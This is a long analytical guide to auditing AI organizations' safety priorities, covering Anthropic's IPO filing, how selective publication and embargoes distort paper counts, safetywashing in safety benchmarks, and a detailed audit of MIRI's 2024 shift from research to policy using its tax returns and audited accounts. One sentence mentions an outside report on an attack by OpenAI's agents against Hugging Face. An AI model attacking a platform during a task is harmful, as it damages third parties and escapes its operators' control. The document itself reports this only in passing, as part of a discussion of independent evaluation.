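A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a prospectus, Form S-1, that describes its business, finances and risks. Anthropic's can help to check older press reports of its headcount. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million in the latest 12 months, up from $1.4 million a year before. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 1,206 percent to $33 billion, from about $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that annual revenue grew 12-fold to about $4.6 billion in 2025, so it was about $0.4 billion in 2024. The last quarter of 2024 can have added no more than that, so revenue in the 12 months to September 2025 was between $2.5 billion and $2.9 billion. Dividing by $1.4 million gives roughly 1,800 to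 2,100 employees. Olson's figure of about 2,000 for February 2026 may therefore have been several months old, unless Anthropic hired very few people that winter.

Safety spending is much harder to find. The Indian Express, drawing on a Reuters review, reported that the draft prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The public version combines all research spending in a single line, so it doesn't show the safety share either.

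An auditor can still make a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware reported that most of Anthropic's compute went to research and development. If "most" means more than half of the $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, and the sample week in July was typical, safety experiments used over $268 million of compute in six months. That is more than 30 times METR's total expenses in 2024, so a small share of a large company's compute can far exceed a nonprofit's whole budget. The estimate assumes that an hour of compute costs the same for every use, and it could be badly wrong if the sample week was unusual.

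Estimates of Anthropic's future commitments differ partly because they count different things. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, counted around $450 billion in cloud agreements. A New York Times tally, cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, reached $807 billion but included agreements that depend on conditions. Mint gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. If Anthropic promised safety a fifth of the compute it had "secured", it would first need to say which of these amounts it meant.

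An auditor should note which version of a prospectus each figure comes from, because companies amend these documents before the sale. The version filed on 26 October contained detailed accounts for the first half of 2026, and Mint's later figures cover nine months.

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by mid-November. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 8 June that the company had announced a confidential filing because it expected the news to leak. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* dates the draft to 22 May and says OpenAI must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang) expected a listing by early 2027.

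*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites a 2025 OpenAI financial statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. The statement shows costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. An auditor should label these figures as reported rather than filed, and replace them when the prospectus appears. The payments to Microsoft roughly indicate OpenAI's compute spending, but they don't show how much of that spending went to safety.

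## Correcting for unpublished work and relabelled spending

Accurate papers, job postings and accounts can still mislead, because an organization may publish only part of its work or relabel existing work and costs. Without seeing the unpublished work, an auditor can still calculate how much it could affect the audit's findings, and can test whether a reported change is only a change of label.

### How selective publication changes a safety share

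Suppose a company finishes 1,000 research projects, 100 on safety and 900 on capabilities. It publishes 80 of the safety projects, because they help its reputation and reveal little to rivals, but only 90 of the capabilities projects. Outsiders who count its papers would calculate a safety share of 47 percent (80 of 170), although the real share is 10 percent.

The general formula is:

Published safety share = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

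Here s is the true safety share of the work, a is the fraction of safety work the company publishes, and b is the fraction of capabilities work it publishes. If the company releases 180 capabilities projects instead of 90, b rises from 10 to 20 percent and the published safety share falls to 31 percent, even though the company is doing as much safety work as before.

| What changed | s | a | b | Published safety share |
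|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| The company publishes more capabilities work | 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| The company withholds more safety work | 10% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| The company halves its safety work | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |

An outsider who sees the share drop from 47 to about 30 percent can't tell from the papers which of the last three rows describes what happened. Only the last row is evidence that the company cares less about safety than it did.

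The formula is simpler when written as odds, the ratio of safety work to capabilities work:

Published odds = true odds × (a / b)

In the first row of the table, the true odds are 1 to 9 and a/b is 8, so the published odds are 8 to 9, a share of 47 percent. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so a group that keeps nine-tenths of its work private can still have an accurate published share if it is equally private about everything. The same published share of 47 percent would mean a true share of 31 percent if a were twice b, but only 5 percent if a were 16 times b.

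Odds also help to judge a trend when a and b are unknown. If a published share falls from 60 to 40 percent, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67, or by a factor of 2.25. Publication habits could explain the whole fall only if a/b also shrank by a factor of 2.25, and a new publishing policy could easily cause that. For a fall from 60 to 10 percent, a/b would have to shrink by a factor of 13.5, which would probably leave other traces, such as a large increase in capabilities papers.

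### The dispute over Anthropic's trend

Finke counted company posts and found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic, but the count missed the company's alignment blog. One commenter made the more basic objection that AI companies publish little of their research on improving their best models, so public posts can't show what fraction of that research is about safety. Finke had expected successful results to come out eventually, perhaps six months late. The commenter replied that companies rarely share such research, though practice varies and many still publish commercially useful safety work.

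Anthropic's stated policy fits the objection. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* describes "releasing a steady stream of safety-oriented research", and one reader summarized the policy as generally withholding capabilities research and publishing the rest. Under that policy a is high and b is low, so safety's share of publications would start high even if safety were a small part of the work. A few extra posts on other subjects could then lower it. If Anthropic published 20 safety posts and five others one year, and 20 of each the next, the share would fall from 80 to 50 percent. Finke suggested that the people behind Claude Code had become more vocal, which is this kind of change.

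The objection doesn't clear Anthropic, however. If the company published a smaller fraction of its capabilities work during those years, b fell, which would have raised the published share. The true share would then have fallen further than the published one.

OpenAI's rising safety share is open to the same doubt. Albergotti reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (February 2024) that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. If a company stops releasing capabilities papers, its safety share will rise even if it hires no safety researchers.

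Secrecy can also reduce what papers contain without reducing their number, so a count of papers would not show the change. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI told Albergotti that big technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

### Publication policies and their effects on a count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment, made one of the clearest public statements of a secrecy policy. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

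Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons. MIRI wanted to move quickly, and writing up half-formed ideas took time without helping outsiders much. It also feared that insights about alignment might help other people build more powerful AI. In his example, the inventors of interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors in calculations, could publish it safely because it doesn't speed up ordinary computing. Probability theory, however, was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. He thought MIRI's work might turn out to resemble either, and that nobody could predict which for years.

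A third reason for withholding work was its effect on researchers' thinking. Some MIRI researchers, Soares among them, said they held back from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, but thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everybody knew the ideas would stay private. This evidence is self-reported by people who favoured the policy, but it is a reason to withhold even ideas that later prove harmless.

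Soares also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, to get scientific feedback and to raise money, since donors would have less to judge. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw some value in the experiment because it would produce data on the effects of such a step. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

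A shortage of MIRI papers after the November 2018 announcement is almost no evidence of idleness, since few papers would appear whether the research was going well or badly. In that announcement, Soares described building software to test ideas and invited engineers to apply, so an auditor could check other records to see whether MIRI hired engineers and what it spent on them.

Company policies are harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from press reports. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026) recounts that report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, along with DeepMind's response that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute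 to research.

An embargo can distort a yearly count even if every paper eventually appears. Suppose a company releases ten capabilities papers and five safety papers a month, so safety papers make up 33 percent of the total. On 1 January it starts delaying all capabilities papers by six months. That year it releases 60 of each, and the safety share rises to 50 percent. The next year the share returns to 33 percent. A chart starting in the first year of the embargo would therefore show a steep decline in the safety share, even though the company's mix of research had not changed.

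The reported limits at DeepMind also affected safety-relevant work. According to the Financial Times, the new approach made it harder to publish studies that could expose weaknesses in products. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Safety researchers often look for weaknesses in models, so such a policy could lower a as well as b. Finke mentioned hearing from DeepMind safety researchers that permission to publish had become harder to get, though that is second-hand.

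At OpenAI, the best first-hand account comes from Miles Brundage, who led its work on readiness for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company's limits on publishing had "become too much" for him. He is a more credible witness than someone who objected to any review, because he thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's.

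In a later dispute over OpenAI's economic research, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025, described a tension in his farewell message between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* attributes that account to WIRED's sources.

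The formula assumes that the chance of publication depends only on a paper's topic. The allegation gives reason to doubt this, although it concerns economic research rather than alignment research. If a company chooses which papers to publish by their results, the number of safety papers may be about right while their findings are too reassuring. Counting papers by topic can't detect this, but an auditor can compare the company's results with those of outside groups that tested the same models.

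### When secrecy is a fair explanation

An organization that believes its work could speed up dangerous AI would violate its stated priority by publishing everything. Companies also have ordinary reasons not to publish, since a paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards can help attackers before the company has fixed the fault. Auditors who treat every unpublished project as a failure will reward groups for releasing things they should have kept private.

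Secrecy can also hide the fact that a group has achieved nothing. It is a more convincing explanation for missing papers if the organization announced the policy before the papers stopped appearing, and if the policy covers the kind of work that is missing. MIRI's announcement meets both conditions for research from late 2018 onwards. A nonprofit meets neither if it first mentions secrecy when a donor asks about its empty publications page.

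Organizations could remove much of the doubt without revealing any results by publishing, once a year, how many projects they finished on each topic and how many of those they released. That would give outsiders a and b directly. Outsiders would still have to trust the figures, but the figures would be specific enough for a former employee to contradict if they were false.

### Dividing shared costs

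Some costs, such as rent or the salary of a director who both does research and meets donors, belong in more than one of Form 990's columns for programmes, management and fundraising. Two reasonable methods of dividing these costs can give noticeably different results.

Redwood Research's 2024 return shows how much a nonprofit's programme share can depend on how it allocates staff pay. Redwood put 91 percent of its spending in the programme column and $275,139 in the management and fundraising columns combined. It paid $606,075 to officers and key employees, so more than half of that pay must have gone in the programme column. Moving a quarter of the pay, about $152,000, to management would lower the programme share to 85 percent. Redwood's allocation is plausible, because more than half of the pay went to its chief scientist, who is a researcher. But a six-point difference between two nonprofits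 could easily come from how they classed a few people's time.

Accounting researchers have found that many US charities get these columns wrong. The Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, run by the Urban Institute and Indiana University in the early 2000s, examined returns for 2000. Among charities with at least $50,000 in private donations, 37 percent reported no fundraising costs. About 13 percent of operating charities reported no management costs. These fractions are too high for volunteer labor to be the usual explanation, though some small groups may have relied on it.

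In *Misreporting Fundraising*, Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2008) checked charities' Form 990s against reports on their telemarketing campaigns filed with state regulators. They found that 74 percent of the returns failed to report the telemarketing costs properly. Their sample contained only charities that used telemarketers, so the rate is weak evidence about alignment nonprofits, but an auditor can use the same method. For example, if a nonprofit's staff page lists a full-time fundraiser and its return shows no fundraising expenses, either the page or the return, or both, must be wrong or out of date.

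A strategy audit usually depends more on how a nonprofit divides costs between its programmes, where errors are harder to spot. Suppose a charity spends $800,000 directly on interpretability and $1.2 million directly on policy. The two teams also share $1 million of office, computing and management costs:

| Method for dividing the shared $1 million | Interpretability | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| By staff, four researchers and six policy analysts | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
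| By use of the computers, 90 percent by researchers | $1.7 million | $1.3 million |

Policy ranks first under one method and interpretability under the other, so if the charity switches methods, its return will show a new top priority even though its staff are doing the same work.

When a charity relabels spending, one programme grows by about as much as another shrinks, while total spending and the amounts for salaries, rent and computing stay flat. The auditor should look for this pattern whenever a category grows suddenly. A charity can produce the same pattern by actually moving four people from policy to research, but staff pages and job titles should then show the move.

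### Following people when a team changes its name

When a company closes or renames a team, its staff may do the same work elsewhere in the company, move to product work or leave. An auditor who only counts team names can't tell which happened. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Critics could report the loss of a safety team, while OpenAI could point to a new team called Mission Alignment.

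Brundage said that the economic research group went to OpenAI's new chief economist, the remaining staff went to other teams, and he was helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment. Fortune (2024) noted that he didn't specify how the other staff were being redeployed. One colleague, who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on governing AI agents, soon left the company and cited the team's dissolution as one reason. So some of the work continued under new names and some probably stopped, but outsiders don't know how much of each.

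The auditor lists the old team's members using papers, acknowledgments and professional profiles, then looks each of them up after six and twelve months. Suppose that of 12 members, five are doing similar work on a new team, three have moved to products, two have left and two can't be found. Then between five and seven are continuing the work, whatever the company calls it. New recruits go on a separate list, because replacing experienced researchers with beginners can keep a team's size steady while changing what it can do.

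Former employees' accounts of departures may not show how much a team shrank, because new hires may have replaced those who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, with about 16 remaining of roughly 30. If he was counting only people from the original 30, and OpenAI had hired ten others by then, the group would have had 26 people. If he was counting everyone still doing the work, it had shrunk by almost half.

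Auditors also need to track projects, because the same people can start different work. A software repository or a series of tests often keeps its name after the team changes. If updates to the repository stop in the month of the reorganization and its main contributors start appearing in product announcements, the new team's name is poor evidence that the old project continues. If the updates continue, critics who announced the end of the work were probably wrong.

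Moving researchers to another team can also matter when their work keeps the same label. The economic researchers who moved from Brundage's team to the chief economist's in 2024 appear to be the group whose publishing limits WIRED reported on a year later. They studied the same topic but reported to someone else, and Cunningham complained about what the company wanted the research to do.

### Work that serves both safety and products

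Much of what companies do, such as training models on human feedback, plausibly counts as safety work, so they rarely need to apply the label falsely. Anthropic counts early work of this kind as safety research, although some in the AI safety community dispute that. Calling it safety work isn't dishonest, but a company would have done much of it for commercial reasons anyway.

This suggests asking what a company would do if it cared only about sales. Delaney and colleagues analysed which kinds of safety research companies have an incentive to pursue. The review found no papers on AI control, and one reader pointed out that companies seemed to have little incentive to work on it. The lack of papers is only weak evidence of neglect, since research on control had barely begun when the review period ended in July 2024. But if a company keeps publishing on human feedback and never on less profitable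 problems, its safety papers are little evidence of whether it would give up profit for safety.

Researchers' reputations can also affect the classification. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that people often treat papers as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote them, which it calls "safety by association". An auditor can test for this by removing names and affiliations before a second person classifies the papers. If many papers lose their safety label, the first classification partly reflected reputation. The study also lists public relations and grant applications as sources of misleading safety labels. Nonprofits, for example, may describe ordinary research as safety work because a funder pays for safety work.

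### Benchmarks that follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al.) mainly examined whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflected progress on safety or just more capable models. Developers use these standard tests to show that a model is safer than the last one.

The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score based on its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated the score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that best captures how the models differ. The score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to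 do worse on the benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising models that outperform people | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 79% |
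| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −67% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, the first four benchmarks are hard to tell apart from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability or training compute. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and call it progress on safety. In one case they cite, Google DeepMind reported a higher score on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety result. That part was included in the test for comparison, and its correlation with capability was 77 percent.

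The correlation doesn't show why the scores rise together. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on making them truthful. The study partly addresses this by including base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants. Among those, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of about 70 percent with capability, so safety training can't be the whole explanation.

The classification of individual benchmarks is less certain. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low, but with only 26 models, the true correlation behind a measured 40 percent could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to almost 70 percent. Some of the researchers had helped create benchmarks in the study, which received both favourable and unfavourable classifications. ETHICS was closely tied to capability, while WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, was judged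 resistant to misuse. WMDP's strongly negative correlation is partly a result of its scoring, which gives a model a lower safety score the more it knows.

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. But the developer may have achieved this without any separate safety effort, which is what an audit of priorities is meant to measure. The study didn't cover interpretability, because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

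All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so an auditor shouldn't apply the percentages to current ones. One reason is that some older robustness tests, which Ren and colleagues thought had probably measured something distinct in earlier models, mostly followed general performance by 2024. When a company claims that its new model is safer, an auditor can still use the method to check whether the score rose more than it did for other models that gained as much in general ability.

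### Recoding old years and reporting a range

Organizations often change their own categories when they change strategy, so figures from before and after may not be comparable. Suppose a nonprofit's annual report for 2023 gives interpretability as 40 percent of its papers, and the report for 2025 gives 70 percent. In between, it began to count evaluations of model behaviour as interpretability. The auditor should classify both years' papers under both definitions:

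| Definition | 2023 (20 papers) | 2025 (20 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Old: interpretability only | 8 papers, 40% | 8 papers, 40% |
| New: interpretability and evaluations | 13 papers, 65% | 14 papers, 70% |

The reported rise of 30 points shrinks to five under the new definition and disappears under the old one. Recoding only the earlier year would not have shown whether the organization had expanded interpretability itself. Financial categories are harder to recode because a return gives totals, not individual transactions. If an organization redefines a programme without restating figures for earlier years, the auditor should break the series at that point rather than present it as continuous.

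When several definitions are defensible, the auditor should report the results under all of them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 42 or 107 safety papers for Google DeepMind, depending on how it credits joint work, and reporting "between 42 and 107" is more honest than reporting either number alone. A reasonable limit is to include only definitions that the organization or an informed critic has proposed, since a range covering every conceivable definition would be too wide to use.

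A wide range can still support a firm conclusion. Suppose safety researchers make up between 5 and 20 percent of a company's research staff under every reasonable definition, and the company has said that most of its researchers work on safety. That claim is false even at 20 percent. If the company had instead promised "at least a tenth", the verdict would depend on the definition, and the auditor should leave the question open.

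### What only inside access can settle

Public records can't answer some questions. Outsiders can't count the projects that a company finished but never released, or learn why reviewers blocked a paper. They also can't see how engineers divide their week between safety and products, or how a nonprofit's finance staff decided to split the rent. Answering these questions would require internal project lists, records of publication decisions, time or compute logs, and the worksheets behind the accounts.

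People who get that access may not be free to publish what they find. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over material from the outside experts who test their models, partly to protect trade secrets. According to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language summary of the report, *Контроль вместо безопасности*, Anthropic keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, though it says the evaluators choose their own methods and write their own conclusions. OpenAI says it doesn't require full editing of the texts but usually removes confidential information.

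When OpenAI reviewed a report by outside researchers on an attack by its agents against the AI platform Hugging Face, it changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection from retaliation.

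An inside report can also be selective, because readers see only what the company allowed to be published. Evaluators can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what the company may remove, then stating in the report how many passages the company removed and whether any of them affected a conclusion.

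## A complete audit: MIRI's 2024 change of strategy

MIRI is a good subject for a complete audit because it announced a large change of direction in a dated text, which can now be compared with its later accounts. In January 2024, after two decades of work centred on the alignment problem, it told supporters that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. Its audited accounts now cover both years since then, and its 2024 tax return also lists staff pay and describes each programme.

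### What MIRI announced

In its January 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI listed three objectives in this order: policy, communications and research. The policy objective was to work towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI until humanity is far better able to understand and secure such systems. The new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, added that policy and communications would likely be "a higher priority for MIRI than research going forward". He also described communications as support for the policy objective, so policy ranked first.

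MIRI changed the order of its priorities slightly in later texts. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed "broad public communication and policy change" as the new top priority. On 29 May, MIRI (2024) described a pivot that put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. Technical governance research covers the technical questions behind regulation and treaties, such as how one country could check that another is keeping an agreement. In January, MIRI had included research that supported its policy goals under "research", the lowest of its three priorities, but by May work of this kind was in the top group.

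The January update also included a dissent from a staff member, who argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as work on safety standards. MIRI's later governance research resembles that suggestion, but nothing public shows that the dissent caused it.

MIRI said that it was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding its research team. An audit that tested only MIRI's ranking of priorities would miss both promises.

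Bourgon wrote that MIRI had shifted its strategy in 2023, so that year partly reflects the new plan and 2022 is a cleaner baseline. But 2022 was also unusual, because MIRI's leaders had concluded by December 2020 that the research push they began in 2017 had "largely failed", and they spent the next two years looking for something better.

### The tests

The update yields five claims:

| Claim | Record to check | Result that would contradict it |
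|---|---|---|
| Policy and communications rank above research | Programme expenses, divided by purpose | Research of lower priority takes more than half in 2025 |
| The communications team is growing | Outreach salaries | No increase from 2023 to 2024 |
| Alignment research continues | Papers, researchers' pay, staff accounts | No sign of it in 2024 |
| The research team is expanding | Research salaries, staff lists | A clear fall |
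| Communications serves policy | No record separates the two | None |

The first test uses 2025 because MIRI was still building new teams in 2024. Because the accounts are already public, an auditor who chooses thresholds now can't prove that the results didn't influence the choice. Applying both the January and May rankings reduces this problem a little, since the auditor can't pick whichever wording gives the preferred answer.

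### Research and outreach spending

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports total expenses of $6,508,701. This includes $5,007,867 in programme expenses, of which $3,249,354 was for research and $1,758,513 for outreach. Copying text from the PDF can separate these amounts from their labels, so an auditor could easily swap them. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) confirms which is which in a labelled table, where both amounts match to within a dollar.

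The audited accounts are also better for comparing years. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) includes figures for 2022, and the *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, dated 15 July 2026, is the newest on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page. The latest return on ProPublica is still for 2024.

| Year | Research | Outreach | Outreach share of programme expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
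| 2022 | $3,579,503 | $193,521 | 5% |
| 2023 | $5,098,504 | $948,460 | 16% |
| 2024 | $3,249,353 | $1,758,514 | 35% |
| 2025 | $1,759,293 | $3,804,017 | 68% |

In 2024, the first full year of a strategy that ranked research last, MIRI spent almost twice as much on research as on outreach. Outreach spending first exceeded research spending in 2025.

The fall in research spending accounts for a little over a third of the rise in the outreach share since 2023. If outreach spending had stayed at its 2023 level, its share would still have reached 23 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. The rest of the rise comes from outreach spending, which quadrupled.

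MIRI also changed where it recorded rent. The rent charged to research fell from $220,364 in 2023 to $37,849 in 2024, while the rent charged to management more than doubled. Excluding rent, research spending fell by 34 percent in 2024 instead of 36 percent, so this change hardly affects the result.

Staff time is a more serious problem. Salaries charged to research fell by $986,395 in 2024, and salaries charged to outreach rose by $1,022,107. Outreach's other costs fell, partly because it made a $200,000 grant in 2023 and none in 2024. The whole increase in outreach spending therefore depends on how MIRI divided its staff costs. According to its accounts, MIRI divides salaries using estimates of employees' time and effort. The outside accountants consider whether management's significant estimates are reasonable, but relabelling staff time could produce the same pattern as a real shift from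 research to outreach.

Relabelling can't explain most of the growth in 2025. Non-staff outreach costs rose from $159,537 to $1,652,471, including $988,832 for contractors and $350,208 for advertising, up from $250 for advertising the year before. MIRI's income from book sales and royalties also rose from $6,272 to $377,593, which reallocating salaries couldn't produce.

A sceptic could go further and reclassify all the growth in outreach staff costs since 2023 as research. Outreach would then have cost about $2.1 million in 2025, or 38 percent of programme expenses. Under this extreme assumption, outreach would no longer be the larger programme, but its share would still have more than doubled in two years.

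### What MIRI counted as research

On the 2024 return, MIRI describes its research team's work as technical research and analysis "in service of AI governance goals". It names three publications from that year:

- *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*
- *Declare and Justify: Explicit Assumptions in AI Evaluations Are Necessary for Effective Regulation*

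All three concern governance, so under the May ranking, some of the 65 percent of programme money that MIRI spent on "research" belongs with policy and communications. A reader who assumes that "research" means alignment research would conclude that MIRI ignored its own strategy and put all of that money into its lowest priority.

The return doesn't divide research spending between governance and alignment, but an auditor can calculate how much had to go to governance for the higher priorities in the May ranking to receive most of the programme money. Half of the programme expenses is about $2.5 million, and outreach cost $1.76 million. Governance research therefore had to cost at least $745,000, or 23 percent of the research budget.

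MIRI probably passed that mark. It mentions no alignment research in its description of the research programme, though the description is incomplete. In a late 2024 reply to a post by Roko on the EA Forum, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that its research included a new Technical Governance Team and some alignment research, "though much less than before". The pay table also suggests that alignment work continued. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both known for mathematical work on alignment, received $466,650 between them in 2024. If MIRI charged all of that to research, it made up about a fifth of research salaries.

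The answer for 2024 is different under the January ranking, which placed all research, even research that supported policy, below policy and communications. Research's 65 percent share that year conflicts with that order. For 2025, the choice of wording doesn't change the answer, because outreach alone took 68 percent.

Other descriptions in the filings are out of date. In the first note to its 2023, 2024 and 2025 accounts, MIRI says it pursues its aim by studying the "mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". The mission statement on its 2024 return still includes building, if necessary, a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals, although MIRI was by then calling for a worldwide halt. Neither passage is good evidence of what staff did in 2024.

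### Papers, staff and vacancies

The three governance papers are good evidence that MIRI did governance work, since anyone can read them. The lack of alignment papers on the return is much weaker evidence about its alignment research, because MIRI chose which publications to list and had made its research private by default in 2018. The return also lists outreach appearances on PBS News Hour, IAI.TV and Machine Learning Street Talk, which an auditor can look up.

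MIRI had 28 people on its payroll at some point in 2024. Three research fellows on the 2023 pay list, Jason Gross, Peter Barnett and Vivek Hebbar, are missing from the 2024 list, while Lisa Thiergart and Gretta Duleba appear for the first time. Apart from the leadership, the form names only a few of the best-paid staff, so a change in the list doesn't establish that anyone left or joined. Job titles don't help much either, because MIRI listed Garrabrant as a research fellow in 2023 and as an employee in 2024. Paper bylines and archived staff pages are better evidence of who stayed.

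Research salaries are a clearer test of whether MIRI kept its promise to expand the team. They fell from $3,290,972 in 2023 to $2,304,577 in 2024 and $1,278,362 in 2025, a drop of 61 percent in two years. The team could have grown on that budget only if the average research salary had fallen by more than 61 percent. MIRI also spent less on research contractors in both years, so it wasn't replacing employees with freelancers.

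MIRI had asked anyone who wanted to join to watch its careers page. In 2024, before any accounts were available, counting the vacancies on that page would have been one of the few ways to check whether MIRI was following its new strategy. The accounts are now better evidence of how it spent its money, and a few surviving copies of the page couldn't outweigh them. A full set of job advertisements could still show whether MIRI tried and failed to hire alignment researchers or stopped trying.

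One piece of evidence against the new priority on policy is that MIRI's reported lobbying spending fell from $232,701 in an earlier year, probably 2023, to $56,933 in 2024. The communications team member who replied to Roko said that MIRI's status as a charity limited its work in Washington. But that limit alone can't explain the fall, because MIRI could have spent up to $475,435 on lobbying in 2024 without paying a special tax, and it spent only 12 percent of that amount.

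There are other innocent explanations. In US tax law, lobbying broadly means trying to influence legislation, so explaining AI risks to officials without taking a position on a bill generally doesn't count. The $200,000 outreach grant in 2023 may also account for most of the earlier figure, though that is a guess. The lobbying total is too narrow a measure of policy work to settle the first claim. An auditor should still report it, because it is the only figure in the return that shows any of that work separately.

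### Why "executive compensation" jumped to 48 percent

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows executive compensation rising from 19.1 percent of MIRI's expenses in 2023 to 48.1 percent in 2024. A donor who saw only those percentages might think that MIRI had started to spend half its money on its leaders. The next line on the page corrects that impression:

| Line | 2023 | 2024 |
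|---|---|---|
| Executive compensation | $1,312,328 | $3,132,826 |
| Other salaries and wages | $2,810,326 | $1,173,478 |
| Total | $4,122,654 | $4,306,304 |

The total rose by only 4 percent, so MIRI must have moved people from the second line to the first. The pay list shows who they probably were. The 2023 executive line equals, within a dollar, the combined pay of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Malo Bourgon, Alexander Vermeer and Benya Fallenstein. These five received $1,513,779 in 2024, less than half of that year's executive line.

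Six other people on the 2024 list received $1,213,693 between them: Garrabrant, Thiergart, Duleba, Demski, Duncan Sabien and Robert Bensinger. MIRI listed each of them only as an employee. The pay of these six and the original five together is still $405,354 less than the executive line, so MIRI probably included all six and some other costs in that line. Garrabrant and Bensinger are the clearest cases of people whose pay moved between lines, because they were also on the 2023 list, when the executive line was too small to include their pay.

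Pay for the five people in the 2023 line rose by 15 percent, and its share of MIRI's expenses rose from 19 to 23 percent. A critic could fairly report that increase, but it is far smaller than ProPublica's percentages suggest.

### How long the reserves would last

MIRI ended 2024 with net assets of $15,242,215, after a year in which it spent $4,973,788 more than it received. Dividing the first number by the second gives 3.1 years. Other reasonable methods give different answers:

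| Method | Years |
|---|---|
| Net assets divided by the deficit on the return | 3.1 |
| The same, but counting unrealized investment gains as income | 3.5 |
| Only net assets without donor restrictions, divided by the deficit on the return | 1.8 |
| Net assets divided by total expenses, assuming no new income | 2.3 |

The third method is probably too pessimistic, because MIRI can spend restricted money on the work donors gave it for. It released about $3.1 million from restrictions in 2024 and $6.4 million in 2025. An automatically generated comment below MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update puts its reserves at two years. An auditor should look for that figure in MIRI's own text before attributing it to MIRI.

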